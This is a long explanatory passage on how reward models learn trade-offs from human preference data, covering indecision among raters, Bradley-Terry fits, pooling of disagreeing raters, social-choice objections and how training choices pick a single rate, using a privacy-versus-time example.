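The arithmetic in the table would be the same if the rater had a precise rate but nobody had asked about offers between 3 and 10 hours. The range would then reflect missing data, and more questions would narrow it. If the rater has no precise rate, more questions can only show where the range begins and ends.

Suppose the rater's gap runs from 5 to 8 hours, and two auditors separately use the halving method with forced choices. Within the gap, the rater answers at random:

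| | First offer | Second offer | Third offer | Range for k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 6.5 hours: accept | 4.75 hours: refuse | 5.625 hours: accept | 4.75 to 5.625 |
| Auditor B | 6.5 hours: refuse | 8.25 hours: accept | 7.375 hours: refuse | 7.375 to 8.25 |

Each auditor has a range less than an hour wide, based on consistent answers, but the two ranges are almost two hours apart. If the rater could say "cannot decide", a single auditor who made all five offers would get a refusal at 4.75 hours, an acceptance at 8.25, and no decision at 5.625, 6.5 or 7.375. The lower edge of the gap is therefore between 4.75 and 5.625 hours, and the upper edge is between 7.375 and 8.25. Each forced-choice auditor had found one edge and mistaken it for the rate. More questions would locate both edges more precisely, but the three hours between them would remain.

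### How often people cannot decide

The study by Nielsen and Rigotti is one of the two experiments on incomplete preferences that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite. Its main sample was 639 people recruited online. They compared gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb, such as one that paid $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. Each participant answered the same 50 questions twice, once with four possible answers, including "don't know", and once as forced choices. 39% of participants said "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons. The most undecided participant gave this answer 17 times out of 50.

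Forced choices produced far more circular preferences, and Nielsen and Rigotti attribute about a third of these to comparisons in which people were indifferent or undecided. They also found that 95% of participants stated a clear preference in one format and the opposite in the other at least once. Some of these reversals must be ordinary mistakes, but the reversals were most common on the questions where other participants most often answered "don't know", which suggests that some people choose without realising they have no settled preference.

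These gambles were very simple choices. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the options more complex and ambiguous, the share of participants who said "don't know" at least once rose to 76%. They conclude that forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple decisions, but suspect that the approximation is worse in complicated ones. Weighing privacy against time seems more like a complicated decision.

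*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) infers incomplete preferences from people's choices instead of asking about them. About half of the participants made choices that are inconsistent with having both complete preferences and Certainty Independence, a standard condition which says roughly that mixing two options with the same sure outcome should not change which one a person prefers. A second experiment tested whether relaxing Certainty Independence, while keeping completeness, could explain these choices. About half of the participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts, and the paper reports that mistakes could not account for the pattern.

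Both experiments involve uncertain outcomes, whereas a rater judging a described exposure may know exactly what will happen. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment on choices without risk, in which participants could select more than one option. Models of incomplete preferences best explained the choices of 22% of participants, and these participants' choices typically distinguished indifference from indecision. Indifference was also common, at up to 19% of comparisons on average. A labelling interface with a single middle button would record indifference and indecision as the same response.

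### Does the rater have a rate after all?

A sceptic can accept all of this evidence and still think the rater has a trade-off rate but does not know what it is. The rater may not know who would open the exposed record, or may not have worked out how much they care about privacy.

Uncertainty about the facts explains little of the indecision Nielsen and Rigotti observed. Among participants who were unsure how likely the word was to be a verb, 43% said "don't know" at least once, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers told a new group the exact probability, the share was the same. They conclude that imprecise tastes are the main cause. The model that fits Cettolin and Riedl's participants instead assumes a range of probabilities, so the source of indecision may differ between tasks.

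Uncertainty about one's own tastes is harder to rule out, because a rater who hasn't discovered their rate and a rater who has none would both answer "don't know". But uncertainty doesn't normally prevent people from choosing. If a is fixed and the rater thinks k is equally likely to be anywhere from 3 to 10, the expected score of any offer is its score at k = 6.5, so the rater could accept 7 hours as the better bet. If a rater understands this and still has no preference about 7 hours, their "don't know" is poor evidence for a hidden rate.

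Giving the rater more time and information would partly test the sceptic's account. If the rater learns what the record contains, thinks it over, and settles on about 7 hours every time, the account looks right for that rater. If they settle on 5 hours one week and 8 the next with the same information, it is hard to say that reflection revealed a rate they already had. An auditor can run this test on a few raters without settling the philosophical dispute, and should record the original "cannot decide" whatever the result.

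### When a language model does the labelling

Developers often use language models in place of human labellers, and a model that always picks a side would leave no indecision in the data to study. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with nine language models from 2024 and 2025 on choices between two patients who need the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When a coin flip was offered as an alternative to choosing, people used it across most of the scenarios and the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but much less than people.

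The researchers also tried replacing the coin with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models still rarely chose them. For human raters, separate options like these would be more useful than a coin, since someone might flip a coin because they judge the patients equal, cannot compare them, or think a lottery is fair.

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models on decisions by 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. They trained on 30 decisions from each person and tested on the other 10. With the coin available, the best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, about as good as a small neural network trained only on these data. Before fine-tuning, none of the four models ever flipped the coin. Afterwards they often did, but in over 60% of those cases the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed over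 75% of the cases where the person had flipped it. Some of this mismatch was unavoidable, because the inputs described the patients but not the person deciding. A developer who checked only how often the models flipped the coin could easily conclude that the fine-tuning had worked.

A labelling model also needs to recognise when a person's stated preferences don't settle a question. For example, if someone prefers A to B and A to C, that doesn't determine whether they prefer B to C. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b on this. The models were much less accurate on undetermined questions than on matched questions with a definite answer, and in several settings their accuracy was close to zero.

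When a person's ranking of single items did not determine which of two bundles they would prefer, all four models made the same error. They nearly always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when the other contained 20 items, and seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. Letting the models write code made no difference, because they wrote the same assumption into their programs. Adding an explicit "not enough information" option helped on some tasks, but Claude then also chose it for questions that had an answer.

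Hosseini and colleagues did not test the labelling of training data, but the same pattern would be harmful there. A labelling model that put privacy first and compared outcomes only by their most important feature would refuse to expose one record in exchange for 6 hours, 12 hours or a thousand. A reward model fitted to those labels would have a k far above 10, although the rater accepts 10 hours. An auditor can check a labelling model by giving it the rater's range of 3 to 10 hours and asking about offers of 2, 6 and 12 hours. It should refuse 2, accept 12 and answer "cannot decide" for 6, which falls inside the range. The auditor should include the 2-hour and 12-hour offers because a model that always answered "cannot decide" would pass a test of the 6-hour offer alone.

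## Turn choice frequencies into sizes and pool the raters

A rater who refuses 3 hours for one record and accepts 10 could have a trade-off rate anywhere between 3 and 10 hours per record. Suppose the company asks a large group of raters, and 70% refuse the 3-hour offer while 80% accept the 10-hour one. A Bradley-Terry fit returns a single rate, 5.66 hours per record. That rate depends on the percentages and on an assumption about why the raters' answers differ.

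### From percentages to score differences

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the general assumption as

P(A chosen over B) = F(r(A) − r(B))

where F is an increasing function, the link function. Anyone who knows F can run it backwards, from a percentage to a score difference. In the Bradley-Terry model, F is the logistic function σ. In Thurstone's model, from 1927, which researchers also fit to language models' own choices, F is the cumulative normal distribution. Sun and colleagues trace the difference to the random variation around each option's score. Normal variation leads to Thurstone's model, and variation with a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on one side, leads to Bradley-Terry.

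Doing nothing scores zero, so each percentage gives the score of an offer directly:

| Link function | Score of 3 hours for one record (30% accept) | Score of 10 hours for one record (80% accept) | Rate k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −0.85 | +1.39 | 5.66 |
| Normal | −0.52 | +0.84 | 5.69 |

The score rises in a straight line with hours, and k is the point where it crosses zero. In both models, k is about 38% of the way from 3 hours to 10, so the noise assumption hardly affects the estimate between those two offers.

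The choice of model matters much more when k lies outside the range of the offers. If the only data are that 99% refuse 1 hour and 95% refuse 3 hours, the fit has to extend the line past both offers to reach k. The logistic model then gives 6.57 hours and the normal model 7.83, because they make different assumptions about how quickly rare choices become rarer. Small errors in the percentages also matter more. If 96% refused the 3-hour offer instead of 95%, the logistic estimate would rise by 0.9 hours. In the original data, changing 70% to 71% raises it by only 0.1. Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that comparisons should be between options that are fairly close in reward.

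Even between the offers, the calculation assumes the noise is the same size for every question. If the 10-hour offer were harder to judge and its noise were twice as large, the same 80% would imply twice the score, and k would be 4.64.

A percentage can also be extreme when the preference is slight. Nearly everyone prefers saving 6.5 hours to saving 6 with the same exposure, although half an hour is a small gain. If each plan had its own score, a Bradley-Terry fit would put the two scores very far apart. A weighted sum limits this gap because the same weight a must also fit the other choices.

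Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use the labels to link frequency to size. They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.10. Their experiments show that finer labels improve a reward model's accuracy. They assume that raters' labels are right on average, and compare this to a weight-guessing contest in which the average of 787 guesses was within a pound of an ox's true weight. But raters may have no common trade-off rate for their answers to average out to, in the way that the guesses averaged out to the ox's weight.

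### Noise or disagreement

The same percentages can arise without any noise. Suppose every rater has a definite rate and always answers accordingly:

| Share of raters | Rate k | 3 hours for one record | 10 hours for one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | Accept | Accept |
| 50% | 6 | Refuse | Accept |
| 20% | 15 | Refuse | Refuse |

Again 70% refuse the first offer and 80% accept the second. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes the share of raters choosing an option as the average of each rater's probability of choosing it. When those probabilities are all 0 or 1, as here, the share measures only how many raters are on each side.

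An auditor can distinguish the two explanations by checking how the same person answered both questions. If everyone had the same rate and made independent mistakes, 6% of raters (30% of 20%) would accept 3 hours but refuse 10, whereas nobody would if the raters fell into the three groups. This check requires a record of who gave which answer, which pooled data sets often lack. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that when raters differ, researchers cannot identify the types of rater from separate pairwise choices and need rankings of three or more answers.

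The three groups' mean rate is 6.6 and their median is 6. If the last group's rate were 1,000 instead of 15, the mean would rise to 203.6 but the median would still be 6. The fitted rate would also still be 5.66, because that group refuses both offers either way. The fitted model therefore accepts a 7-hour offer in both cases, although accepting it produces an average gain of 0.4 hours under the original rates and an average loss of 196.6 hours under the new ones.

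The mean isn't necessarily the right target. Averaging in hours assumes that an hour matters equally to everyone. If we assume instead that a record matters equally to everyone, we average how many records an hour is worth to each rater, which gives 4.05 hours per record in the original group and 4.28 in the new one. The median is 6 under either assumption. The mean therefore depends on a comparison between people that we can't get from their choices. A single rater can also shift it a long way by claiming a rate of 1,000.

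### What the fit does with hidden differences

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out in general how a Bradley-Terry fit combines conflicting answers. They call anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. They prove that the fit ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate score for each option.

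Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, each option's predicted average share of wins equals its actual share. Raising an option's score raises its predicted share against every rival, so options with a higher actual share must have higher scores. They trace this equality to Zermelo in 1929, although the early papers assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda count replaces each rater's utility for an option with the share of options they rank below it, and then averages. A rater with k = 1,000 therefore has no more influence than one with k = 15 if both rank the available options in the same order. This protects the result from people with extreme preferences, but it can leave serious harm uncounted. In one of their examples, a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out information about grants for low-income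 students, because most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count gives the same order as average utility when hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Ordinary carelessness meets these conditions, but the differences between the three groups do not, because the groups disagree more about plans that expose more records.

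The fitted ranking can differ from the ranking by average value even when a majority always prefers the option with the higher average. In their counterexample, 60% of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value option B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values option C at 2. A has the highest average and wins 60% of the vote against both B and C. B gets only 40% against A but 90% against C, so its average vote share is 65%, compared with 60% for A, and the fit ranks B first.

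No method of fitting the same data would solve the problem in general. Suppose half the raters accept 6 hours for one record. The two halves might have rates of 2 and 7 hours per record, with a mean of 4.5, or 5 and 15, with a mean of 10. Averaged in hours, the offer is worth accepting in the first case and refusing in the second, but the raters give the same answers in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method using only pooled comparisons gets the order of averages wrong in some cases like this. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a similar impossibility result for finite data sets.

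### How the mix of options changes the rate

Because Borda count averages over rivals, the ranking of two options can depend on which other options the developer includes. Return to the three groups with rates of 2, 6 and 15. If the only choice is between doing nothing and saving 5 hours for one record, 70% choose nothing. Now add two worse plans, which save 4 and 3 hours and also expose one record:

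| Option | Wins against nothing | Wins against the other plans | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours for one record | 30% | 100%, 100% | 77% |
| Nothing | – | 70%, 70%, 70% | 70% |
| 4 hours for one record | 30% | 0%, 100% | 43% |
| 3 hours for one record | 30% | 0%, 0% | 10% |

The 5-hour plan now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed and 70% of raters would still rather have no plan. Its ranking rose because it easily beats strictly worse plans.

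A weighted sum of hours and records doesn't prevent this. Here is what it learns from the same raters when the developer asks about different pairs, each equally often, and does not restrict the signs of the weights:

| Pairs in the data | Fitted rate k | The 5-hour offer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 10 hours, each against nothing | 5.66 | Refuse |
| 3, 4 and 5 hours, each against nothing | None, because a = 0 and b is positive | Refuse |
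| The same, plus every pair among those three plans | 4.78 | Accept |
| 7, 10 and 14 hours, each against nothing | None, because a = 0 and b is negative | Accept |

In the second row, 30% accept every offer, so the fit gives hours no weight and refuses even 20 hours for one record, an offer all the raters would accept. In the last row, 80% accept every offer, and the fit would accept even 1 hour, which all the raters would refuse. An auditor who sees only the fitted weights couldn't tell that these four models came from the same people.

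Sampling answers from a language model is likely to produce a lopsided mix. Halpern and colleagues point out that the answers cluster around a few ideas, so one substantive answer may appear in many slightly different versions. Adding near-duplicates can change the rewards of unrelated answers. Uneven pairing can also distort rankings. In simulations where strong options were mostly compared with other strong options, *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (2025) found that Borda-type scores mainly reflected success against options of similar strength and ranked the options poorly overall. A Bradley-Terry fit can correct for the strength of the options each one was compared with, but how well it does so depends on its assumptions.

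Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the four-option example, if the raters with k = 15 falsely claim to prefer the 3-hour and 4-hour plans to the 5-hour plan, the 5-hour plan's average share of wins falls to 63% and doing nothing ranks first again.

### A distribution in place of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should return a distribution of scores for each option, to represent how the score varies with hidden context. They call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each option, and the predicted chance that raters choose A over B is

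P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, as in an ordinary fit. A wide distribution suggests that raters disagree about an option, or judge it by different standards.

To test the method, the researchers trained reward models on a data set with two kinds of labels, some for which answer was more helpful and others for which was less harmful. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data by the opposite standard, so that the model couldn't infer the standard from the prompt. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The cautious versions rank answers by the lowest 1% of the score distribution:

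| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

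The distributions helped only when the researchers used them cautiously; otherwise, both new models did worse than the standard one on jailbreaks. The method did detect the mixture of standards. In the mean-and-deviation version, the answer accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels and 77% with harmlessness labels, but only 53% with both.

One weakness of the method for measuring trade-off rates is that its formula draws the two scores independently, even though the same person judges both options. Across the three groups, scores for the 5-hour and 4-hour plans vary widely, but every rater scores the 5-hour plan exactly one hour higher. Even with the correct means and standard deviations, the formula predicts that only 56% of raters prefer the 5-hour plan, though all of them do. If the last group refuses every offer in the data, the method also can't distinguish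 a rate of 15 from a rate of 1,000 for that group. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the method recovers the true distribution. The method is better suited to finding contested options than to estimating how much each group cares.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops the idea by assigning a probability to each of several quality ratings, and reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. A distribution over ratings can have two peaks, one for raters who like an answer and one for those who dislike it. But this model also treats the two answers' scores as independent, so it would have the same difficulty with the 5-hour and 4-hour plans.

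### Objections from social choice theory

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, and its standards allow more precise objections to pooling. One standard is that an option should win if it beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Borda count can violate this. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue beats each rival by three votes to two, but Borda count chooses red because red gets the most votes across all pairs, 7 to blue's 6.

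Another standard is unanimity, also called Pareto optimality. If everyone prefers A to B, A should have the higher reward. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that a Bradley-Terry fit with a weighted-sum reward can break this rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out their construction. Everyone agrees on how to rank two options that differ only slightly, but choices among the other options determine the weights, which put those two in the wrong order.

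Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that disagreement keeps the fitted weights small, because a large weight adds a lot to the loss whenever some voters choose the other way. The total weight is therefore in effect limited, and most of it goes to fitting comparisons that are common or involve large differences. A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. They prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one if the weights have a suitable limit.

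A third line of criticism concerns how much average utility a method can lose. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities between 0 and 1, and with a parameter β for how reliably they choose the option they prefer. Many choices by one person would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant, but a few choices from each of many people do not. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a worst case in which the best achievable average utility is about β/2 times what the method achieves, or about 5 times when β = 10.

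Standard training has a worst case at least about twice as bad. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original one, and under that restriction the worst case grows exponentially with β. If the developer draws the two options in a pair together instead of independently, no function of β bounds the worst case. These are worst cases over all possible groups of raters, so they don't measure how much a typical reward model loses.

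### Proposed replacements

Gölz and colleagues find that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible worst case, about β/2, even when the trained model must stay close to the original. The method learns how often people prefer each answer to each other answer, rather than a single score for each, and then looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average. Without the restriction to stay close to the original model, it matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which *Jackpot!* also recommends. In the four-option example, doing nothing beats each plan with 70% of the vote, so the method chooses to do nothing however many inferior plans the developer adds. When the choice is between a single offer and doing nothing, it accepts offers above 6 hours and refuses those below, as the median rater would. It would still accept 7 hours if the last group's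 rate were 1,000, so it doesn't solve the problem of strong minority preferences.

Many developers use something close to majority rule, perhaps without intending to. Halpern and colleagues note that prominent systems often replace several raters' labels for a pair with the majority's choice before fitting. With unlimited data and a separate score for each option, the fit then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland voting rule. In the office example, 70% refusing and 80% accepting would both become 100%. The data would no longer contain information about sizes, so k could again be anywhere from 3 to 10.

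Hollender and Kraiczy prefer to keep the standard training method and change the data. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, a weighted-sum reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space equally and all involve differences of the same size, though it can still violate majority rule. Their voters are written principles, such as "more helpful" or "less toxic", because large groups of people rarely agree unanimously. In the office, their result suggests including trades between hours and records in many proportions, instead of clustering the offers between 3 and 5 hours. Halpern and colleagues describe a related proposal by Procaccia and colleagues, who reweight the Bradley-Terry penalty so that near-duplicates have little effect.

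### The case for the standard model

Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well. Sun and colleagues support it with a proof that, under its assumptions and with enough comparisons, a neural-network reward model converges to the true reward up to a constant. They also argue that only the order of the answers matters, which assumes there is one right order. When raters disagree, someone has to decide whose order to use or how to combine the different orders.

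Borda count has some advantages for combining raters' preferences. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours broadly acceptable answers over answers that a narrow majority loves and others strongly oppose, although critics say this leads to bland results. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among voting rules that award points for an option's place in each person's ranking, only Borda count can be computed from pairwise percentages. A developer who has only those percentages and wants a rule of this kind must therefore use Borda count.

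The standard fit also does reasonably well in the office when the questions are well chosen, such as offers of 3 and 10 hours. Its rate of 5.66 is then close to the median of 6, so the two rates lead to different decisions only for an offer between 5.66 and 6 hours. The larger errors came from badly chosen pairs, which a developer can avoid without replacing the model. However, these offers don't show whether 20% of raters have a rate of 15 or 1,000. To find out, the auditor would have to offer those raters more than 10 hours or ask them to state an amount.

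## Find out what picked the rate in training

The rater's two answers allow any rate from 3 to 10 hours per record, but a fitted model uses only one. Whatever makes a learning method return one reward function out of the many that fit the data is its selection rule. Developers sometimes choose this rule deliberately, but often it is a side effect of default settings. Here is what several rules return for the rater who refuses 3 hours for one record and accepts 10:

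| Selection rule | Rate k | 6 hours for one record |
|---|---|---|
| One step of gradient descent from zero weights | 0 | Accept |
| Very strong penalty on squared weights | Close to 0 | Accept |
| Flat prior on 1/k, median | 4.62 | Accept |
| Largest margin, each comparison scaled to unit length | 4.68 | Accept |
| The same, with hours entered as minutes | 4.62 | Accept |
| Flat prior on log k, median | 5.48 | Accept |
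| Flat prior on k, median | 6.5 | Refuse |
| Largest raw margin | 6.5 | Refuse |
| Extremely long training without a penalty | Close to 6.5 | Refuse |

The rules that return a rate near zero are inconsistent with the rater's refusal to expose a record in exchange for 3 hours. All the others fit both of the rater's answers but give different results for the 6-hour offer. None of them uses any further information about how much privacy matters.

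### Margins

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have long needed rules for choosing among rewards. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) sorts most early methods into maximum-margin, maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods. A maximum-margin method picks the reward that makes the expert's choices beat the alternatives by the largest margin.

In the office, refusing 3 hours beats accepting by b − 3a points, and accepting 10 hours beats refusing by 10a − b. Doubling both weights doubles both margins, so the method has to fix the scale. With a = 1, the margins are k − 3 and 10 − k. Raising k widens one and narrows the other, so the smaller margin is largest when they are equal:

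k − 3 = 10 − k, so k = 6.5

Fixing the length of the weight vector, √(a² + b²), gives the same rate. But the result depends on the size of the trades. If the rater had accepted 20 hours for two records instead of 10 hours for one, a weighted sum would still imply only that k is below 10. The margin on that trade would double, though, and solving k − 3 = 2(10 − k) would give a rate of 7.67.

Scaling each comparison to unit length removes this effect. The comparisons correspond to the vectors (−3, 1) and (10, −1), which contain the multipliers of a and b in the two margins. Their lengths are √10 and √101, so the condition becomes

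(k − 3)/√10 = (10 − k)/√101, so k = 4.68

Doubling a trade no longer changes the rate, but changing the units now does. Entering the hours as minutes gives the vectors (−180, 1) and (600, −1) and a rate of 277 minutes, or 4.62 hours. Entering them as 40-hour weeks gives a rate of 6.45 hours, so the assistant refuses the 6-hour offer that it would have accepted with hours or minutes.

The definition of the margin also matters. Roy gives the example of a criterion that adds up the gaps between the expert's action and the best alternative in each situation. In the office, the total is (b − 3a) + (10a − b) = 7a, which doesn't depend on b. If the length of the weight vector is fixed and the reward has to fit both answers, this criterion favours the smallest b allowed, which gives k = 3.

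A margin requirement can also be unstable. Metelli and colleagues estimate the feasible reward set, which postpones the choice of a single reward. They show that if every acceptable reward must make the expert's actions better by some minimum amount, an arbitrarily small change in the estimated environment can move the set by a fixed distance.

### Priors

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a prior, which gives each possible reward a probability before the method sees any choices. It then applies Bayes' rule:

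P(reward | choices) ∝ P(choices | reward) × P(reward)

If the rater never makes mistakes, the probability of their two answers is 1 for every k from 3 to 10 and 0 for every other k. The result is therefore the prior restricted to that range, so within it, everything comes from the prior:

| Prior is flat on | Median k | Mean k | Probability that k is below 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5 | 6.5 | 43% |
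| log k | √(3 × 10) = 5.48 | 5.81 | 58% |
| 1/k | 2/(1/3 + 1/10) = 4.62 | 5.16 | 71% |

All three priors can seem neutral. A flat prior on k suits someone who thinks in hours per record, and a flat prior on 1/k suits someone who thinks in records per hour. A flat prior on log k treats both units alike. Roy cautions that choosing the prior carefully requires considering what one expects the true reward to look like, but a developer with no such expectations about privacy can't follow this advice.

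If the rater can make mistakes, the method no longer confines k to the range 3 to 10. With a Bradley-Terry rater, a = 0.5 and a flat prior over all values of k, the median is still 6.5, but 38% of the probability lies outside that range.

Although the Bayesian approach depends on the prior, it helps an auditor because it makes the selection rule explicit and returns a probability for every rate. The uncertainty stays visible until someone reduces it to one number. How to reduce it is also a choice, because the median and the mean can differ. The approach is harder to use for large models, partly because common versions need compute-intensive sampling to calculate the probabilities.

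### Maximum entropy

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert is more likely to behave in ways that earn more reward:

P(behaviour | reward) ∝ exp(total reward)

Behaviours with equal reward are then equally likely. If two plans each score 1 and doing nothing scores 0, the expert picks each plan 42% of the time and does nothing 16% of the time. Entropy measures how random behaviour is. Roy describes the aim as behaviour that is as random as possible while still earning reward, so that the solution commits as little as possible to any one reward function.

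Cautious behaviour does not guarantee a cautious trade-off rate. When the only choice is between an offer and doing nothing, the formula gives the probability of acceptance as σ(score), which is the Bradley-Terry model. The method then searches for the weights that make the rater's answers most probable. Because those answers contain no mistakes, doubling any weights that reproduce them all makes the answers even more probable, so no weights are best. The rate therefore depends on how the developer runs and limits the training.

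### When training stops

Most developers fit a reward model by gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that lowers the penalty fastest. Each comparison pulls the weights along its own vector with a strength of 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the same as the margin above. If both weights start at zero, both gaps are zero and both comparisons pull with strength ½. The first step is therefore along

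½ × (−3, 1) + ½ × (10, −1) = ½ × (7, 0)

The two comparisons push b in opposite directions and cancel out, because the rater avoided an exposure in one and accepted an exposure in the other. Only a increases, so k = 0. The model now gives weight to saved hours but none to records, so it would accept the 3-hour offer that the rater refused. Later steps correct this mistake because the model gets the 3-hour comparison wrong, so that comparison changes the parameters more than the other does.

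A strong penalty on large weights has a similar effect. Suppose the developer minimises

−log σ(b − 3a) − log σ(10a − b) + (λ/2)(a² + b²)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is very large, the best weights are tiny and both gaps are close to zero. The two comparisons then pull with almost equal strength, and the weights again point nearly along (7, 0). The table shows how the rate changes with longer training, using a step size of 0.1, and with weaker penalties:

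| Steps, no penalty | Rate k | Penalty λ, trained to the end | Rate k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 0.01 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 0.001 | 6.1 |
| Limit | 6.5 | Limit as λ approaches 0 | 6.5 |

Both columns approach the rate with the largest raw margin. Without a penalty, the weights keep growing, and a comparison with a large gap m pulls on them with a strength of only about e^(−m). If one gap grew much faster than the other, its pull would fade and the other gap would catch up. The gaps therefore stay about 1.2 points apart as they grow, so their ratio approaches 1. The gaps are equal when b − 3a = 10a − b, which gives k = 6.5.

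But training approaches this limit extremely slowly. The difference between the gaps is a × (13 − 2k), so k is roughly 6.5 − 0.58/a, and a grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Training takes about a thousand steps to reach 6.0 but more than ten billion to reach 6.4, so in practice the stopping point determines the rate.

An auditor would notice the early rates in the table, because a model with k below 3 misranks one of the rater's own answers. Later changes are much harder to notice. If a developer weakened the penalty from 0.01 to 0.001, the decision about the 6-hour offer would change, but the model would still rank every comparison in the data correctly.

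### Where training starts

Sometimes the starting weights matter however long training lasts. In an earlier case, every task exposed one record for each 5 hours it saved, and unlimited data fixed only a − b/5, at 0.2. Every comparison in such data is a multiple of (5, −1), so gradient descent can move the weights only along that line. Here is where it ends up from three starting points:

| Starting weights | Starting rate | Final weights | Final rate |
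|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | None | a = 0.19, b = −0.04 | −0.2 |
| a = 0.5, b = 1 | 2 | a = 0.40, b = 1.02 | 2.5 |
| a = 0.5, b = 3 | 6 | a = 0.79, b = 2.94 | 3.7 |

All three models make identical predictions about the training data. The first has a negative b, so it raises the score for exposing a record even when this saves no time. Raters in the data liked packages that contained exposures, and training attributed part of their approval to the exposures. The other two models started with different rates, and part of that difference remains after training.

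If no training comparison involves an exposure, b stays at its initial value. Large reward models start from language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and may already treat some outcomes as better than others.

### Different seeds, similar accuracy

Nobody can solve for the trade-off rate of a network with billions of weights as we did for the network with two weights. But an auditor can repeat the training with one thing changed and compare the results.

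*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. The researchers pretrained five copies of the T5 language model on general text at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each size and each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, holding helpful dialogue, and writing summaries that are faithful to their source.

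The 25 models were nearly indistinguishable on held-out data similar to the training data. At the largest size, their accuracy on the Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 new answers more than half the time, for both the Reddit summaries and dialogue, at every size.

The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. The answers that one reward model scored highest also got fairly high scores from models built on the same pretrained copy, but significantly lower scores from models built on other copies. The gap did not disappear in larger models. Disagreement also grew when the researchers trained a language model to maximise one reward model's scores, especially if they let it move far from its original behaviour. These models are small by today's standards,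 and the researchers measured scores and rankings, not trade-off rates. Still, the pattern is the same as in the office example, where models with rates of 4, 6 and 8 all rank 2-hour and 12-hour offers correctly but disagree about 6-hour offers.

### Llama, Gemma and the greatest thing ever

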